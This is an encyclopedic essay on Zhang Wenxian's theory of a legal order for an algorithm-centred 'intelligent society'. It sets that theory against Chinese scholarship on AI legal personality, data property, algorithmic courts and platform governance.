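# Zhang Wenxian on law in an intelligent society

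## Zhang Wenxian and the idea of an intelligent society

Zhang Wenxian (张文显), born in 1951, is a Chinese legal theorist who has also headed a provincial high court. He argues that big data, artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies are creating a new kind of society, the intelligent society (智能社会), which needs a new legal order. He puts the algorithm at its centre. An algorithm is a step-by-step computer procedure, and he mostly means those that rank, price, recommend or make decisions about people. His main statement of the idea is *Constructing Legal Order in an Intelligent Society* (2022), an article in the journal Frontiers of Law in China.

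Zhang's article appeared during a boom in Chinese legal scholarship on AI. In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a programme for leading the world in AI by 2030, and many legal scholars responded. Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (roughly, "A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI-law research"), wrote that research on AI in criminal law had exploded from 2017 and guessed that the plan's policy signal had contributed. Liu complained that much of the new work joined "AI" to "law" more or less at random, or mistook ordinary questions about applying a statute for deep theoretical ones. Ma Changshan (马长山, 2018) was more excited. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), Ma wrote of a "legal revolution" and counted the dominance of algorithms among the marks of the age. Zhang is closer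 to Ma, but Liu's complaint is relevant to his work because a theory of epochs is easy to attach to any new technology.

### A theorist in office

Zhang made his academic career at Jilin University in north-eastern China. China Vitae, a biographical database, records that he graduated from its law department in 1977, took a master's degree there in 1982 and became dean of the law school and vice-president of the university. He was also a judge. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Higher Court President Appointed Adjunct Professor* (2010) lists him as President of the Higher People's Court of Jilin Province.

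In his lecture in Xi'an on that occasion, Zhang said that China had already entered the stage of a "lawsuit society", described the strain this put on the courts, and proposed judicial reforms. Twelve years later he made his argument about the intelligent society in much the same way, moving from a new stage of society to overstretched institutions and then to reform.

By 2020 he held many offices. Jilin University's staff page *ZHANG Wenxian* (2020) lists him as a vice-president of the China Law Society, the national association of legal professionals and scholars, as director of its academic committee and as a member of its Party group, the committee through which the Communist Party leads an organisation from inside. He convened the law panel of the State Council body that assesses academic degrees and the panel that reviews law proposals for the National Social Science Fund, which also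 paid for the project behind Ma's article. He sat on the advisory committee of the Party's central project on Marxist theory, and he had edited or co-edited 16 textbooks. Someone in these posts has a say in which legal research gets money, what a law degree requires and what students read. In December 2023 he was still director of the academic committee. Zhong (2023), in *Human Rights Protection in the Digital Age*, reported that he told a Beijing seminar that three of President Xi Jinping's global initiatives rest on common human values.

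For these reasons, readers take Zhang's theories as a fair guide to the legal ideas Chinese officials favor. The theories are still a scholar's, and Chinese law journals publish arguments against them.

Four of his publications from these years bear on the theme, the first two only indirectly:

- "Human Rights Jurisprudence in the New Era", in The Journal of Human Rights, 2019.
- "The Moderation of Social Governance and the Construction of the Social Governance Jurisprudence", in China Legal Science, 2019.
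- "No numbers, no human rights", in the newspaper Beijing Daily, 2 September 2019. The Chinese word for "number", 数字, also means "digital", which is surely the sense here.
- "Constructing Legal Order in an Intelligent Society", in Frontiers of Law in China, 2022.

Zhang seems to have taken up the intelligent society late in his career. Jilin University credited him with 317 papers by 2020. The selection it lists is mostly on the rule of law, the courts and human rights, and includes no title about AI.

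### The legal terms

Renting a flat illustrates the legal terms the argument depends on. The tenant and the company that owns the building are legal subjects, which means they can hold rights and bear duties. The flat is the legal object, the thing those rights and duties are about. Goods, services and data can also be legal objects. A statute may oblige the landlord to return the deposit when the tenant leaves. A legal principle (法理) is a reason that justifies such a rule, in this case that nobody should get richer at another's expense without good grounds. Legal order exists when all of this works, so that tenants hand deposits to strangers, most landlords return them, and hardly anyone consults the statute.

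Liu Zuoxiang (刘作翔, 2020), in *构建法治主导下的中国社会秩序结构* ("Building a Chinese structure of social order led by the rule of law"), describes norms as a necessary element of social order, and order as the result of norms. Liu says that China has several kinds of norm and therefore several kinds of order, and that the rule of law should lead them. On this understanding, an AI statute would produce a new legal order only if people and companies changed their behavior.

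Legal principle matters a good deal to Zhang, who published an article in 2017 under the English title "Jurisprudence: the Common Concern of Jurisprudence and the Central Theme of Law". The title sounds circular only because English uses "jurisprudence" for both 法理, the reasons behind rules, and 法理学, the general theory of law. When he calls the order he wants for the intelligent society "jurisprudential", he probably means it in the sense of 法理.

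### Four societies and their centres

In Zhang's account, legal order centred first on land in agricultural society, then on the market in industrial society, and then on the network in information society. With the rise of the intelligent society, it is coming to centre on algorithms.

"Centred on" could mean several things, and the most natural meaning shifts from stage to stage. (The legal institutions that follow are illustrations, not Zhang's own examples.)

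In a farming society, land is the law's chief object because it is the main form of wealth, and so most of what people inherit, mortgage, pay tax on and fight over in court. Imperial Chinese law, for example, let a household short of money give up a field for a lump sum and keep the right to buy it back later at the same price, an arrangement called *dian* (典).

A market is not an object in that sense, since nobody inherits one. Industrial law centres on the market if its main job is to let strangers deal with each other. The limited company is a good example, because it lets people invest in a business that others run and risk only the money they put in.

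A copyright dispute can illustrate both the network and the algorithm. A user uploads a song that belongs to somebody else. Under the safe harbour rule, the platform escapes liability as long as it removes the song once the owner complains. The law is treating the network as a place where people act, and the platform as its caretaker. In the 2022 special issue of Frontiers of Law in China that opens with Zhang Wenxian's article, another scholar, Zhang Jiyu, finds that copyright enforcement around the world has gradually moved away from safe harbours towards checking uploads beforehand. Platforms adopted detection software voluntarily, courts imposed heavier liability on them, and legislators revised the underlying principles. An algorithm now does much of what a complaining owner and a platform employee used to do.

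The four centres are a form of wealth, a way of exchanging things, an infrastructure and a procedure. This mixture makes the scheme hard to test, because there is no common standard for judging whether the algorithm is the successor of land, though a historian may reasonably think that different sorts of thing mattered most in different centuries. The song example also shows how little may change between two stages. The owner, the right and the platform stay the same, and only the timing of the check and who or what carries it out differ.

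Other Chinese writers count the stages differently. The Tsinghua University Press chapter *迈向智能社会* ("Towards an intelligent society") describes humanity as moving from industrial society to intelligent society, and attributes disagreements about such schemes to different beliefs about what drives social development. Shi Ying (石英, 2024), in *技术驱动的社会转型与中国特色社会学学科发展* ("Technology-driven social transformation and the development of sociology with Chinese characteristics"), treats the intelligent society as the advanced phase of the information society. Shi sees the release and conversion of matter, energy and information as the driving force, and says output grows by addition in agricultural society, by multiplication in industrial society and exponentially in intelligent society. Shi also holds that China is making two overlapping and uneven transitions, from farming to industry and from industry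 to the intelligent society. If Shi is right, this fits poorly with a theory that gives each society a single centre, because one legal system has to serve farmers, factory workers and platform couriers at the same time.

### From the stages to a new legal order

Zhang draws a practical conclusion from the history. The revolution in intelligent technologies is causing "critical challenges to the current legal order", he writes, and building a new one is "an urgent task". The reasoning that would carry him from one to the other can be set out in three steps:

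1. A society's central resource shapes its law.
2. In the society now emerging, that resource is the algorithm.
3. The legal order must therefore change in kind, and amending the old rules will not be enough.

The first step has decent support in a weak form. Yu Shengfeng (余盛峰), in *全球信息化秩序下的法律革命* ("Legal revolution under the global information order"), lists inventions that remade parts of the law: writing led to written law and codes, standard coinage to the idea of debt, and double-entry bookkeeping to modern company and financial law. But these are inventions, not central resources, and they don't match up one per epoch. Coinage, for example, changed the law of debt without becoming society's central resource. Yu does see one great break, from a legal order organised around energy and matter to one organised around information, with intellectual property as its core branch. That break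 began in the 1980s, well before anyone spoke of an intelligent society, and it would put Zhang's third and fourth stages on the same side.

The third step depends on what "in kind" means, and Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2018) gives the most radical answer in *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'death' of law"). Yu argues that law's core function is to keep certain expectations stable even when people violate them. If a driver runs a red light, nobody concludes that red now means go. Law in this sense does not learn, and Yu calls this "deep non-learning", a play on the "deep learning" of computer science. A machine-learning system, by contrast, revises its predictions when new data contradict them. On this view, if such systems took over law's work, law would lose the function that defines it.

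Most legal scholars want something far milder. Wang Liming, writing in the same special issue as Zhang, asks for an updated Civil Code. Mei Xiaying (梅夏英, 2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The fundamental issues of AI law"), puts deep-learning algorithms and the relation between humans and machines at the centre of only one branch of law, and thinks the time for a unified AI statute has not fully come. The state has also been deliberate. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, noted that as of June 2026 China had committed itself to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting. Zhang falls somewhere between the extremes. He wants more than an updated code, but his new order still includes law, since justice and "people centeredness" are among its features.

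The remaining step, the second, is the most open to objection. Wu Dezhi (伍德志, 2024), in *数字人权再反思* ("Rethinking digital human rights"), argues that digital technology strengthens industrial society without fundamentally changing its structure or operating logic. That structure is functional differentiation, an idea that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made famous. On this theory, modern society consists of separate systems such as the economy, politics, law and science, each with its own test of what counts. In the economy the test is whether something pays, and in law it is whether something is lawful. On Wu's account, digital technology adds computing within each system but leaves the boundaries between them in place. A ride-hailing company, for example, sets fares by algorithm, but it does so to make money, as a bus company would, and a judge who uses software to find similar cases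 still has to decide which party the law favours.

Wu thinks the technology gives every system new ways to expand that harm other systems and the individual. Wu relies on digital human rights (数字人权), which are claims about data, algorithms and access to digital life, to keep the systems within their boundaries. Wu denies that these rights rest on a single, integrated digital society, but is not sceptical of the rights themselves. Zhang Kaibo (2026), in *Protecting digital human rights for the digitally disadvantaged*, reported that Wu called for vulnerable groups to have equal access to digital resources.

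Wu's abstract is about human rights rather than stages of legal order and does not name Zhang Wenxian, but its argument still poses a difficulty for Zhang's. If the intelligent society is industrial society with better machinery, the market is still at the centre and the algorithm is one of its tools. Ding Xiaodong, another contributor to the special issue, raises a further difficulty by arguing that the law should regulate algorithms case by case, because they differ according to who uses them, on what and in which field. If an algorithm that filters songs and one that sets taxi fares need different rules, "the algorithm" begins to look like a label for many small things.

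Zhang could reply that legal order, as he writes, "is transforming", so he can grant that industrial structures persist and still expect them to give way. He could add that the market stage never abolished land law, and that a new centre can coexist with the old ones. He also rests part of his case on a "governance deficit" (治理赤字), the gap between the problems a technology creates and the capacity of existing rules and institutions to deal with them, which can open without any change of epoch. But relying on the deficit weakens his larger argument, because if it is reason enough for new law, the four stages are unnecessary, and Wang Liming's updated code might close the gap.

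A better defence is probably Qi Yanping's, again in Frontiers of Law in China. Qi argues that relations between people are coming to run through technology, that this is producing a new social structure, and that the major threat to freedoms and rights now comes from non-state power. A large platform writes rules, enforces them and profits from them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of separate social systems. Wu could answer that this is the economy expanding at the expense of the other systems, which digital human rights ought to stop. Deciding between them would require a legal problem that makes sense only if the boundaries between systems have gone. The copyright filter is not obviously such a problem, because an owner, a platform and a user are still arguing about who may copy a song.

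## How AI changes the subjects, objects and methods of law

Zhang's claim that intelligent technologies challenge the current legal order is easier to test as three questions: whether AI changes who can hold rights and duties, what those rights are about, and how people make, apply and study law. Zhang does not divide the claim this way himself. In the abstract of his 2022 article, he describes an order centred on algorithms but does not name a new legal subject or object or take a position on whether an AI system could be a legal person. Other Chinese scholars have taken positions on that question, sometimes angrily.

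### Who can hold rights and duties

The government's 2017 AI plan called for work on AI's status as a legal subject. In *“电子人”法律主体论* ("The 'electronic person' as a legal subject"), Guo Shaofei (郭少飞, 2018) argues that AI should have that status. Guo defines an electronic person as an electronic machine or system that has features of human intelligence and acts with some autonomy. It doesn't need a mechanical body. A cash machine doesn't qualify because it only follows fixed steps.

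Guo's precedents are not strong. In 2010 Japan entered Paro, a robot seal that keeps old people company, in a household register with its inventor as the father. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" of a car, and in 2017 Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen. The register entry gave Paro no property, and the American letter only interpreted a word in vehicle-safety rules. A more serious precedent is a European Parliament resolution of February 2017, which suggested exploring, for the long term, a status of electronic person for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause. But the resolution did not create that status, and Guo concedes that the precedents are few and that some are only suggestions.

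Guo makes a better argument with the case of a care robot that detects that supplies are running low and orders more by itself. The goods are of good quality, but the patient doesn't think they are worth the price. If the robot is a legal object, like a telephone, the patient has bought the goods and must pay. Guo expects patients would therefore trust their robots less and put more effort into checking on them. If the robot is an electronic person, it can be the patient's agent, like a human carer sent to the shop, and the law of agency decides who bears the loss. Guo says this would cut the cost of such dealings significantly, but does not measure the saving.

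Suppose the patient had allowed 200 yuan for the order and the robot spent 500. If a human carer had done that, the patient could normally refuse the purchase, unless the shop had good reason to think that the carer had authority. A shop that has filled the same robot's orders for months has a very good reason, so in that case the patient pays, as before. If the patient does get out of the deal, the shop can claim its loss from the agent, but the robot, unlike a human carer, has no money. Guo proposes a double structure, in which the people or companies behind the electronic person pay indirectly for the harm it does and have reduced liability. The electronic person therefore pays for nothing itself. The patient may not need it either, because Chinese consumers can already return most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason, and a spending limit in the robot's software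 would stop the order.

Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential reflections on the legal status of AI agents"), rejects legal personality for robots altogether. Feng argues that a legal person must have a will, meaning that it understands its rights and duties and can choose or correct its conduct accordingly, and that the law must also have reason to grant it standing. Slaves had a will, but the law denied them standing. Companies do have standing, and Feng says that they borrow their will from human beings. For example, when a director signs a contract as the company's articles provide, the law treats the signature as the company's. A robot acts by itself, so no human being supplies its will in this way.

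Feng thinks a robot is more like a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee that gets hit for taking another's banana learns not to take it, but it learns only what will happen if it does, not that taking bananas is wrong. Feng believes a learning machine is in the same position. The care robot might stop placing 500-yuan orders after they brought complaints, without understanding that it had no right to spend the money. Feng also finds that if a robot does harm, people pay in any case, whether the money comes from the owner, maker or user, from a compensation fund, or from compulsory insurance like that for drivers.

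The will condition is the weak part of this argument. A newborn baby understands nothing about rights and duties but is still a legal person, with parents to act for it. The comparison with a chimpanzee is also outdated, because language models can now explain why an agent should keep to a budget, which no chimpanzee can do. Feng could answer that a model is still reproducing patterns and recognises no duty, but a court would struggle to check that. The argument about payment is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine.

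Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the civil-law personality of AI"), took a middle position. Shi argues that no legal principle prevents AI from having legal personality, and proposes using compulsory insurance money to give AI its own assets, much as registered capital does for a company. But Shi thinks the change isn't urgent, because existing law can still cope, and that it should be made only if it serves human interests.

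By 2024 the rise of generative AI had given the supporters a new argument. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (["Rethinking the legal-subject status of AI"]), a 2024 article, proposes treating AI as a person of limited civil capacity with a guardian. Chinese law gives a ten-year-old this status. The child can buy a pencil alone but needs a parent's consent for purchases that don't suit the child's age. The parent can refuse consent afterwards, and under this proposal the patient could do the same with the 500-yuan order. This is simpler than agency, because the patient can reject the order without having to show what the robot was told to do. It is less clear how a shop would know that it was dealing with such a customer, or who would be the AI's guardian if the patient had dementia and needed a guardian too. Guardians also pay for the damage their wards do, so a human would again be liable.

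The two camps largely agree on who pays. They differ more over whether the people behind a machine should be able to cap what they owe. Feng illustrates the danger with a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as the animal's "own" property, then tells a passer-by bitten by the pet that they can collect no more than that. Shareholders have roughly this protection because it makes investment possible. Feng accepts that a society might also tolerate a cap for robots, in the form of a compensation fund, to help the industry. But Feng thinks such a cap doesn't require calling the robot a person.

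Zhang's phrase "people centeredness" is compatible with too many positions to show whether he supports legal personality for AI, and the safest reading is that he leaves the question open. The phrase sounds like Feng's view, but *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024, "AI as a fictional legal subject, revisited") also starts from a human-centred order and concludes that AI should be a legal subject, within limits and under a supervisor. Cheng Mai (程迈, 2024), in *数字时代"人"之法学概念的调整* ("Adjusting the legal concept of the 'person' in the digital age"), would drop the human-centred view of technology but give more weight to people's emotional needs.

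### What rights are about

The claim about legal objects is stronger, at least for data. In 2017 the courier company SF Express and Alibaba's logistics arm stopped sharing parcel data with each other. Ma counts their dispute among China's data wars and complains that civil law is inadequate for explaining what data is, who owns it or who may use it. Chinese courts have mostly avoided the question of ownership by asking whether a rival competed unfairly or took a trade secret. This protects less than ownership would, because the owner of a field can keep everybody out, while a company with a claim for unfair competition can only stop certain kinds of conduct. The narrower remedy has some merit, because a parcel record concerns the sender, the recipient, the courier and the shopping platform, and all of them can hold a copy at once.

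The question is more pressing for virtual property. Someone breaks into a gamer's account and takes a sword that other players would buy for 5,000 yuan. Ma objects that criminal law can treat this only as a computer crime, meaning interference with a system or its data. If the law classed the sword as property, the crime would be theft and would centre on the player's loss. Ordinary property law doesn't fit the sword well either, because it exists only while the game company runs its servers. The Civil Code mentions data and online virtual property but leaves their protection to other laws.

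None of this requires a new legal order. Wang Liming (王利明, 2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law scholarship in the age of AI"), lists data among the matters that need adjustment, along with personality rights, intellectual property and liability for harm. Yu Shengfeng argues more radically that traditional property no longer captures what drives an information economy, but that argument dates from 2013 and does not depend on AI.

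Machine-made poems and pictures are a closer test of what AI itself adds. Liu argues that copyright protects original human creation, so a machine's output is not a work and the debate about protecting it is a false problem. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture from an image generator was a work, and that its author was the person who had chosen the prompts and settings. The court had a real question to decide, so Liu was wrong to call the problem false. But the court answered it by applying the old concepts of work and author to a new setting, as Liu recommends.

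The algorithm itself is the least promising of the new objects. Companies have owned software and kept its workings secret for decades. People complain about how companies use it. Ma describes taxi apps that quote higher fares to big spenders and give thrifty passengers less chance of getting a car. A passenger who complains about this wants a fair fare, not ownership of the algorithm. If algorithms belong at the centre of a legal order, it is because they make decisions, including some that officials and judges used to make.

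### Making, applying and studying law

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers from private companies wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. According to Ma's retelling of the case, thousands of people were treated unjustly as a result. The legislature had not changed the law, but the programmers' errors were applied to people seeking benefits as if they were law. Ma still thinks governments will inevitably write more rules as code, which takes effect without an official applying it, and wants standards of fairness for the people who write it. The case supports Zhang's emphasis on algorithms, but it also shows that the problem began with ordinary software, long before an intelligent society.

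In the courts, AI mostly helps with applying the law. Ji Weidong (季卫东), in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of AI"), thinks it can help judges treat like cases alike and make their rulings more predictable, but warns that legal argument may become a formality. If a program has already matched the facts to a hundred earlier sentences, a lawyer who says that this defendant is different has to argue against the average of those sentences. Ji therefore wants legal experts to supervise the machine's learning and designers to leave room for interpretation. Ji's more ambitious proposal is to build into the software the values that lawyers argue from and give them weights.

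An example Feng takes from research on computerised sentencing shows the difficulty with weights. Researchers split "criminal record" into six elements, which combined into more than 700 exactly defined possibilities. A computer can list them quickly, but someone still has to decide which justify a longer sentence.

Liu was less impressed by AI in the courts and compared dictation software to a clerk giving up handwriting. The comparison suits the tools of 2019 better than language models that can draft a judgment. Liu also complained that enthusiasts were putting such systems into courts before properly discussing why courts should use them, and this criticism has held up better.

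Using data to study law differs from using it to decide cases, because a research mistake does not by itself send anyone to prison. Qiu Zeqi, Li Haolin, Zhang Pingwen and colleagues (2025), in *专家知识数据化与文科智能* ("Turning expert knowledge into data, and AI for the humanities and social sciences"), propose to convert the knowledge of legal experts into datasets. Researchers would first decide which knowledge to include, then reorganise it, and then design the technical means of converting it. For example, an experienced judge's sense of when a contract is unfair would become a set of labelled cases. Such a dataset could later train a court's software, so the research is not fully separate from court practice.

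In the 2020 speech *新文科建设与卓越法治人才培养* ("Building the new liberal arts and training outstanding legal talent"), Xu Xianming (徐显明) called for a "new law studies" in which scholars use AI, and algorithms in particular, to combine quantitative and qualitative methods. This change in methods was part of a larger programme, in which Xu also wanted the humanities to move from a Western framework of ideas to a Chinese one.

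### Ma's legal revolution and Zhang's legal order

Four years before Zhang's article, Ma set out a detailed scheme of legal change under the headings of values, relations and acts. Under values, Ma expects new ideas of justice for data, code and algorithms, covering questions such as who may profit from personal data and whether outsiders can inspect a program. Under relations, Ma predicts that robots will inevitably become legal subjects, but gives more detail about platforms. Taobao, JD.com and Tencent each settle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year. Ma sees a contest between the state, the platforms and ordinary people, in which any two may combine against the third. For instance, the state may help consumers against a platform, or work with the platform to control them.

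On legal acts, Ma argues that the same conduct can have a different legal meaning online. Ma's example is peer-to-peer lending, in which many small investors lend to strangers. Ma wrote in 2018 that it was unlawful offline without official approval but welcome online as a financial innovation. Chinese regulators had closed the last of the lending platforms by the end of 2020, which suggests that an apparently new kind of legal act may be an old one that regulators have not yet dealt with. Ma is more persuasive on mixed acts of people and machines. If a self-driving car hands control back to its driver in an emergency and then crashes, it is hard to say whose act the crash was.

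Ma's scheme gives legal method a single sentence, on changes such as correlation replacing causation. Zhang also differs from Ma in treating the information society as a stage that is already giving way to another, where Ma describes a passage from industrial to information society. Ma says that legal change has no blueprint and cannot depend on human design, and expects the new system to grow out of long experiment, whereas Zhang writes that constructing it is urgent. This is probably their most important difference in practice. On Ma's view, a legislature faced with the care robot could reasonably wait for a few hundred disputes and see how judges decided them, while Zhang's urgency is a reason to settle the principles first.

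### A jurisprudence for the intelligent era, and the charge of false problems

Zhang wants more than a new statute; he calls for a "new jurisprudential legal order". The same article's keywords include "rational legal order", which may be another translation of the same Chinese phrase. If so, the phrase could refer to legal principle (法理), or it could echo the German sociologist Max Weber's term "legal-rational", which describes authority based on impersonal rules and which Chinese writers translate with the same two characters.

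Zhang's abstract does not set out what this jurisprudence would cover or explain why the existing branches of law are not enough. However, he criticises the legal order as a whole, and the care robot suggests how the argument might go. Contract law can settle whether the order binds the patient, product liability deals with a defective robot, and data protection covers what the robot records in the bedroom. But how much of a frail person's judgement a machine should take over is a question for all three branches rather than for any one of them. A general theory could provide an answer that also applies to machines that choose medicines or investments.

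Liu would doubt that any of this needs a new theory. Liu holds that AI has challenged no basic legal doctrine, only the application of existing knowledge in new settings, and gives examples that are embarrassing for the field. A paper in a leading law journal discussed thefts from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China installed its first cash machine in 1987. Other scholars built theories on a robot that killed a worker in a German Volkswagen factory in 2015. Liu says the robot was an ordinary automated machine and the death an ordinary industrial accident. Feng opens with the same accident but reaches a conclusion that Liu would endorse. Liu considers Sophia, one of Guo's precedents, a publicity stunt. On criminal punishment for robots, Liu points out that repair shops delete machines' data every day without needing a conviction.

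Liu also argues that the field faces a dilemma, because weak AI, which does limited tasks, raises few legal problems, while strong AI with a will of its own is too remote to legislate for. This leaves out the care robot, which can commit a patient's money without instructions and without a will of its own. Software that shops for its user is now on sale, so the case is no longer hypothetical. It may not need new doctrine, but it is a real problem.

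Supporters of digital law, as the field now calls itself, tend to point to its success. Sun Jianwei (孙建伟, 2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How law journals should respond to digital law"), describes it as one of the fastest-growing legal disciplines and credits the journals with giving it scale and helping young scholars. Sun acknowledges that critics often call the work anti-intellectual or imaginary, and that the journals have themselves benefited from the boom. Growth is a poor answer to Liu's complaint of an academic bubble, because a bubble would also produce growth. The field's vocabulary has grown too, and now includes digital justice, algorithmic justice and computational justice, although the last two both concern the design and use of algorithms. Xu's appeal to social need is a better defence, because gamers lose virtual swords and courier companies fight over parcel records. That need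 justifies research on those disputes, but scholars can do the research without accepting that a new kind of society has arrived.

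## The risks Zhang sees and the legal order he proposes

Zhang considers a new legal order urgent because of a "governance deficit", a shortfall in rules and institutions. The phrase comes from politics. Xi Jinping used it in May 2017, at a forum on China's Belt and Road investment programme, to describe the world's failure to manage its common problems, whereas Zhang applies it to a stage of society, the intelligent society.

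A society could close a governance deficit by governing better or by slowing the technology down. In the abstract, Zhang mentions only better governance and doesn't explain why the rules are falling behind.

One possible reason is the speed of technological change. Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025), in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* ("Adaptive government in the age of AI"), write that technology used to bring a major change every ten years and now brings an upheaval every three, while command-and-control bureaucracies are rigid and respond late. They recommend flexible legislation and new forms of organisation. Ma thinks the problem is more fundamental: existing rules don't cover the new conduct, the reasoning behind them explains less and less, and courts have difficulty settling the disputes.

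If Hu and colleagues are right, a regulator could close much of the gap by amending the rules every few months, without a new jurisprudence. Zhang's proposal makes more sense if Ma's diagnosis is correct, because faster amendments don't help if the reasoning behind the rules is wrong.

### The risks, and whether they include loss of control

Zhang's abstract names no particular risks. Its keywords include "smart algorithms" and "digital human rights", which suggests that he is worried about what algorithms do to people, but it does not mention discrimination, surveillance or unclear liability. A typical list of Chinese worries appears in the essay *中國人工智能立法*, whose author is the legal theorist Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠). Each worry on it corresponds to an interest that the law protects, or could protect:

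- Algorithmic discrimination threatens equal treatment, for example if a lender's software turns down applicants from one province.
- Invasion of privacy threatens people's control over information about themselves.
- Unclear responsibility threatens a victim's chance of compensation.
- Job losses threaten livelihoods, which the law protects only in part, through such things as severance pay.
- Loss of control threatens human autonomy, which AI might weaken until it dominates people.

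Sun doesn't think legislators should work from such a list, because doing so means treating AI as uniform and its risks as simultaneous, and anxiety ends up driving regulation. Sun splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, the capability to act, and 智, which is closer to understanding, and traces many of the risks to a mismatch between them. For example, an assistant might be able to make bank transfers but not recognise a fraud. The obvious remedy is to stop it making transfers, which reduces the problem without making the law better able to deal with it.

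It is unclear from Zhang's abstract whether he has loss of control over AI in mind. "People centeredness" could cover it, but neither the abstract nor the keywords mention safety or control. The idea was available to him, since a Chinese government committee on AI had issued eight principles in June 2019, one of which was that AI should be secure and controllable. But his article appeared months before ChatGPT, when loss of control seemed more remote.

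It has since become a common theme in China. Cheng Le and Gong Xuan, in *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, argue that large language models are helping to bring about a new type of intelligent entity, in "species-level antagonism" with human beings. Mei is calmer and thinks humans should lead once they give up the illusion that AI is self-aware. Mei would base the law on human priority and safety, with rules on matters such as alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, with laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep it there, as the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"). If Zhang's proposed legal order doesn't cover control of AI, it is now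 behind official policy.

### Five features of the new order

Zhang wants the new order to be scientific, people-centred, just, inclusive and co-governed. His abstract lists these features without defining them, so the following is an interpretation, using food delivery as an example. In 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that delivery platforms' software kept shortening the time allowed for each trip, and that riders ran red lights to avoid fines.

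A scientific order would rest on evidence. A legislator would look at accident figures before capping deliveries per hour, and a platform would test how a new time limit affects crashes as well as late meals. A court might call a technical expert. The evidence could show how many injuries a shorter limit causes, but not how many are acceptable in exchange for faster delivery.

People-centredness offers part of an answer. Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026), in *智能之治* ("Governing intelligence"), take it to mean treating people as ends and not as means, from the design of a system to its use. Software that learns from past deliveries treats riders as means, because each rider who speeds helps to shorten the time limit for everyone else. A people-centred platform would have to base its time limits on what a careful rider can manage. Chinese regulators took a similar position in July 2021,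 when they told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. But the principle also applies to customers, and it doesn't determine how long they should wait.

Justice matters most when something goes wrong. A rider who was late because a lift had broken down should be able to contest the fine, and a court should be able to make the platform show how it decided on the penalty. Legislators would have to give the right to contest fines to all riders, including the many who don't count as employees.

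"Inclusive" can mean that everyone shares the benefits, including old people who can't use the app. Fu and colleagues treat this as a separate value, fairness, and point to China's interim rules on human-like AI services, which give special consideration to children and the elderly. Chinese officials also speak of "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) regulation, which means tolerating new businesses while supervising them. Fu and colleagues describe trials in which regulators let firms experiment, spread what works and stop any test whose risks they can't control. For example, a city might let a platform try delivery robots in one district.

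Co-governance (共治) means that the state shares rule-making and oversight with companies, professional bodies and the public. The Party used it as a slogan before it became a theory about AI, and the project behind Ma's 2018 article was about social governance that people "build, govern and share" together. Fu and colleagues want large companies to set up independent ethics reviews, industry associations to write standards, and the public to have rights to information, participation and oversight. Platforms, riders, traffic police and restaurants could negotiate delivery time limits. A similar group could decide how strict copyright filters should be. Zhang Jiyu (2022) studied these filters in *Jurisprudential Foundation of the Algorithmic Enforcement and Regulation of Law*.

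The features of Zhang's legal order are informative mainly where they conflict, since hardly anyone would argue for an unscientific or unjust one. If a delivery robot on trial knocks over a pedestrian, tolerance for innovation has exposed that person to a risk they never agreed to. The legislator could forbid the trial, or allow it and require the platform to insure everyone on the pavement. Science and co-governance can also conflict. Accident figures may support a delivery time limit of forty minutes, while riders, who are paid per order, prefer thirty. Zhang's abstract doesn't rank the features, but Fu and colleagues call safety a red line and say that its priority over other values needs to be spelled out.

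### What "jurisprudential" would add

Zhang's word "jurisprudential" could refer to legal principle or to Weber's legal-rational authority, and which one he means affects the requirements algorithms would have to meet under his proposed legal order.

Delivery software meets Weber's standard of impersonal rules very well, since it fines every late rider by the same formula and cannot be bribed. If Zhang means legal principle, consistency is not enough. The platform must also have a reason that makes the fine fair, and it has none if a broken lift delayed the rider by ten minutes. This reading fits his demand for justice better and is probably what he intends.

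It is also harder to put into practice. Mei argues that current ideas about making algorithms transparent, accountable and explainable do not yet form a consistent theory, and won't until researchers can open the "black box", the hidden process by which a deep-learning system reaches its results. A platform can explain its formula for fines, but perhaps not why its system allowed 28 minutes for one trip and 35 for another. A court could avoid some of this difficulty by judging the time limit itself instead of how the software set it. The limit is probably reasonable if careful riders usually meet it.

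### Qi Yanping on private power and duties

Co-governance treats companies as partners in making the rules. In *Changes of Legal Scenarios in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, from the same special issue, Qi Yanping (2022) treats such companies as part of the non-state power that most threatens freedom. Qi calls this threat "horizontal", in contrast to the "vertical" power of the state. Qi warns that an "Intelligent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, turns individuals into objects. Hu and colleagues similarly warn of a "technological Leviathan" that grows out of algorithmic power and data monopolies.

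Qi responds by putting more weight on duties. Many Chinese legal theorists hold to a "rights standard" (权利本位), which makes rights the starting point of law and treats duties as a means of serving them. Qi wants to correct this with an "obligations standard" to cure what Qi calls "rights disability", which presumably refers to rights that people have but can't use. For example, a rider may have the right to contest a fine of 50 yuan, but can't see the platform's data and would spend more than 50 yuan on a lawsuit. If the platform has a duty to publish its method and check it for accidents, riders benefit even if none of them ever sues.

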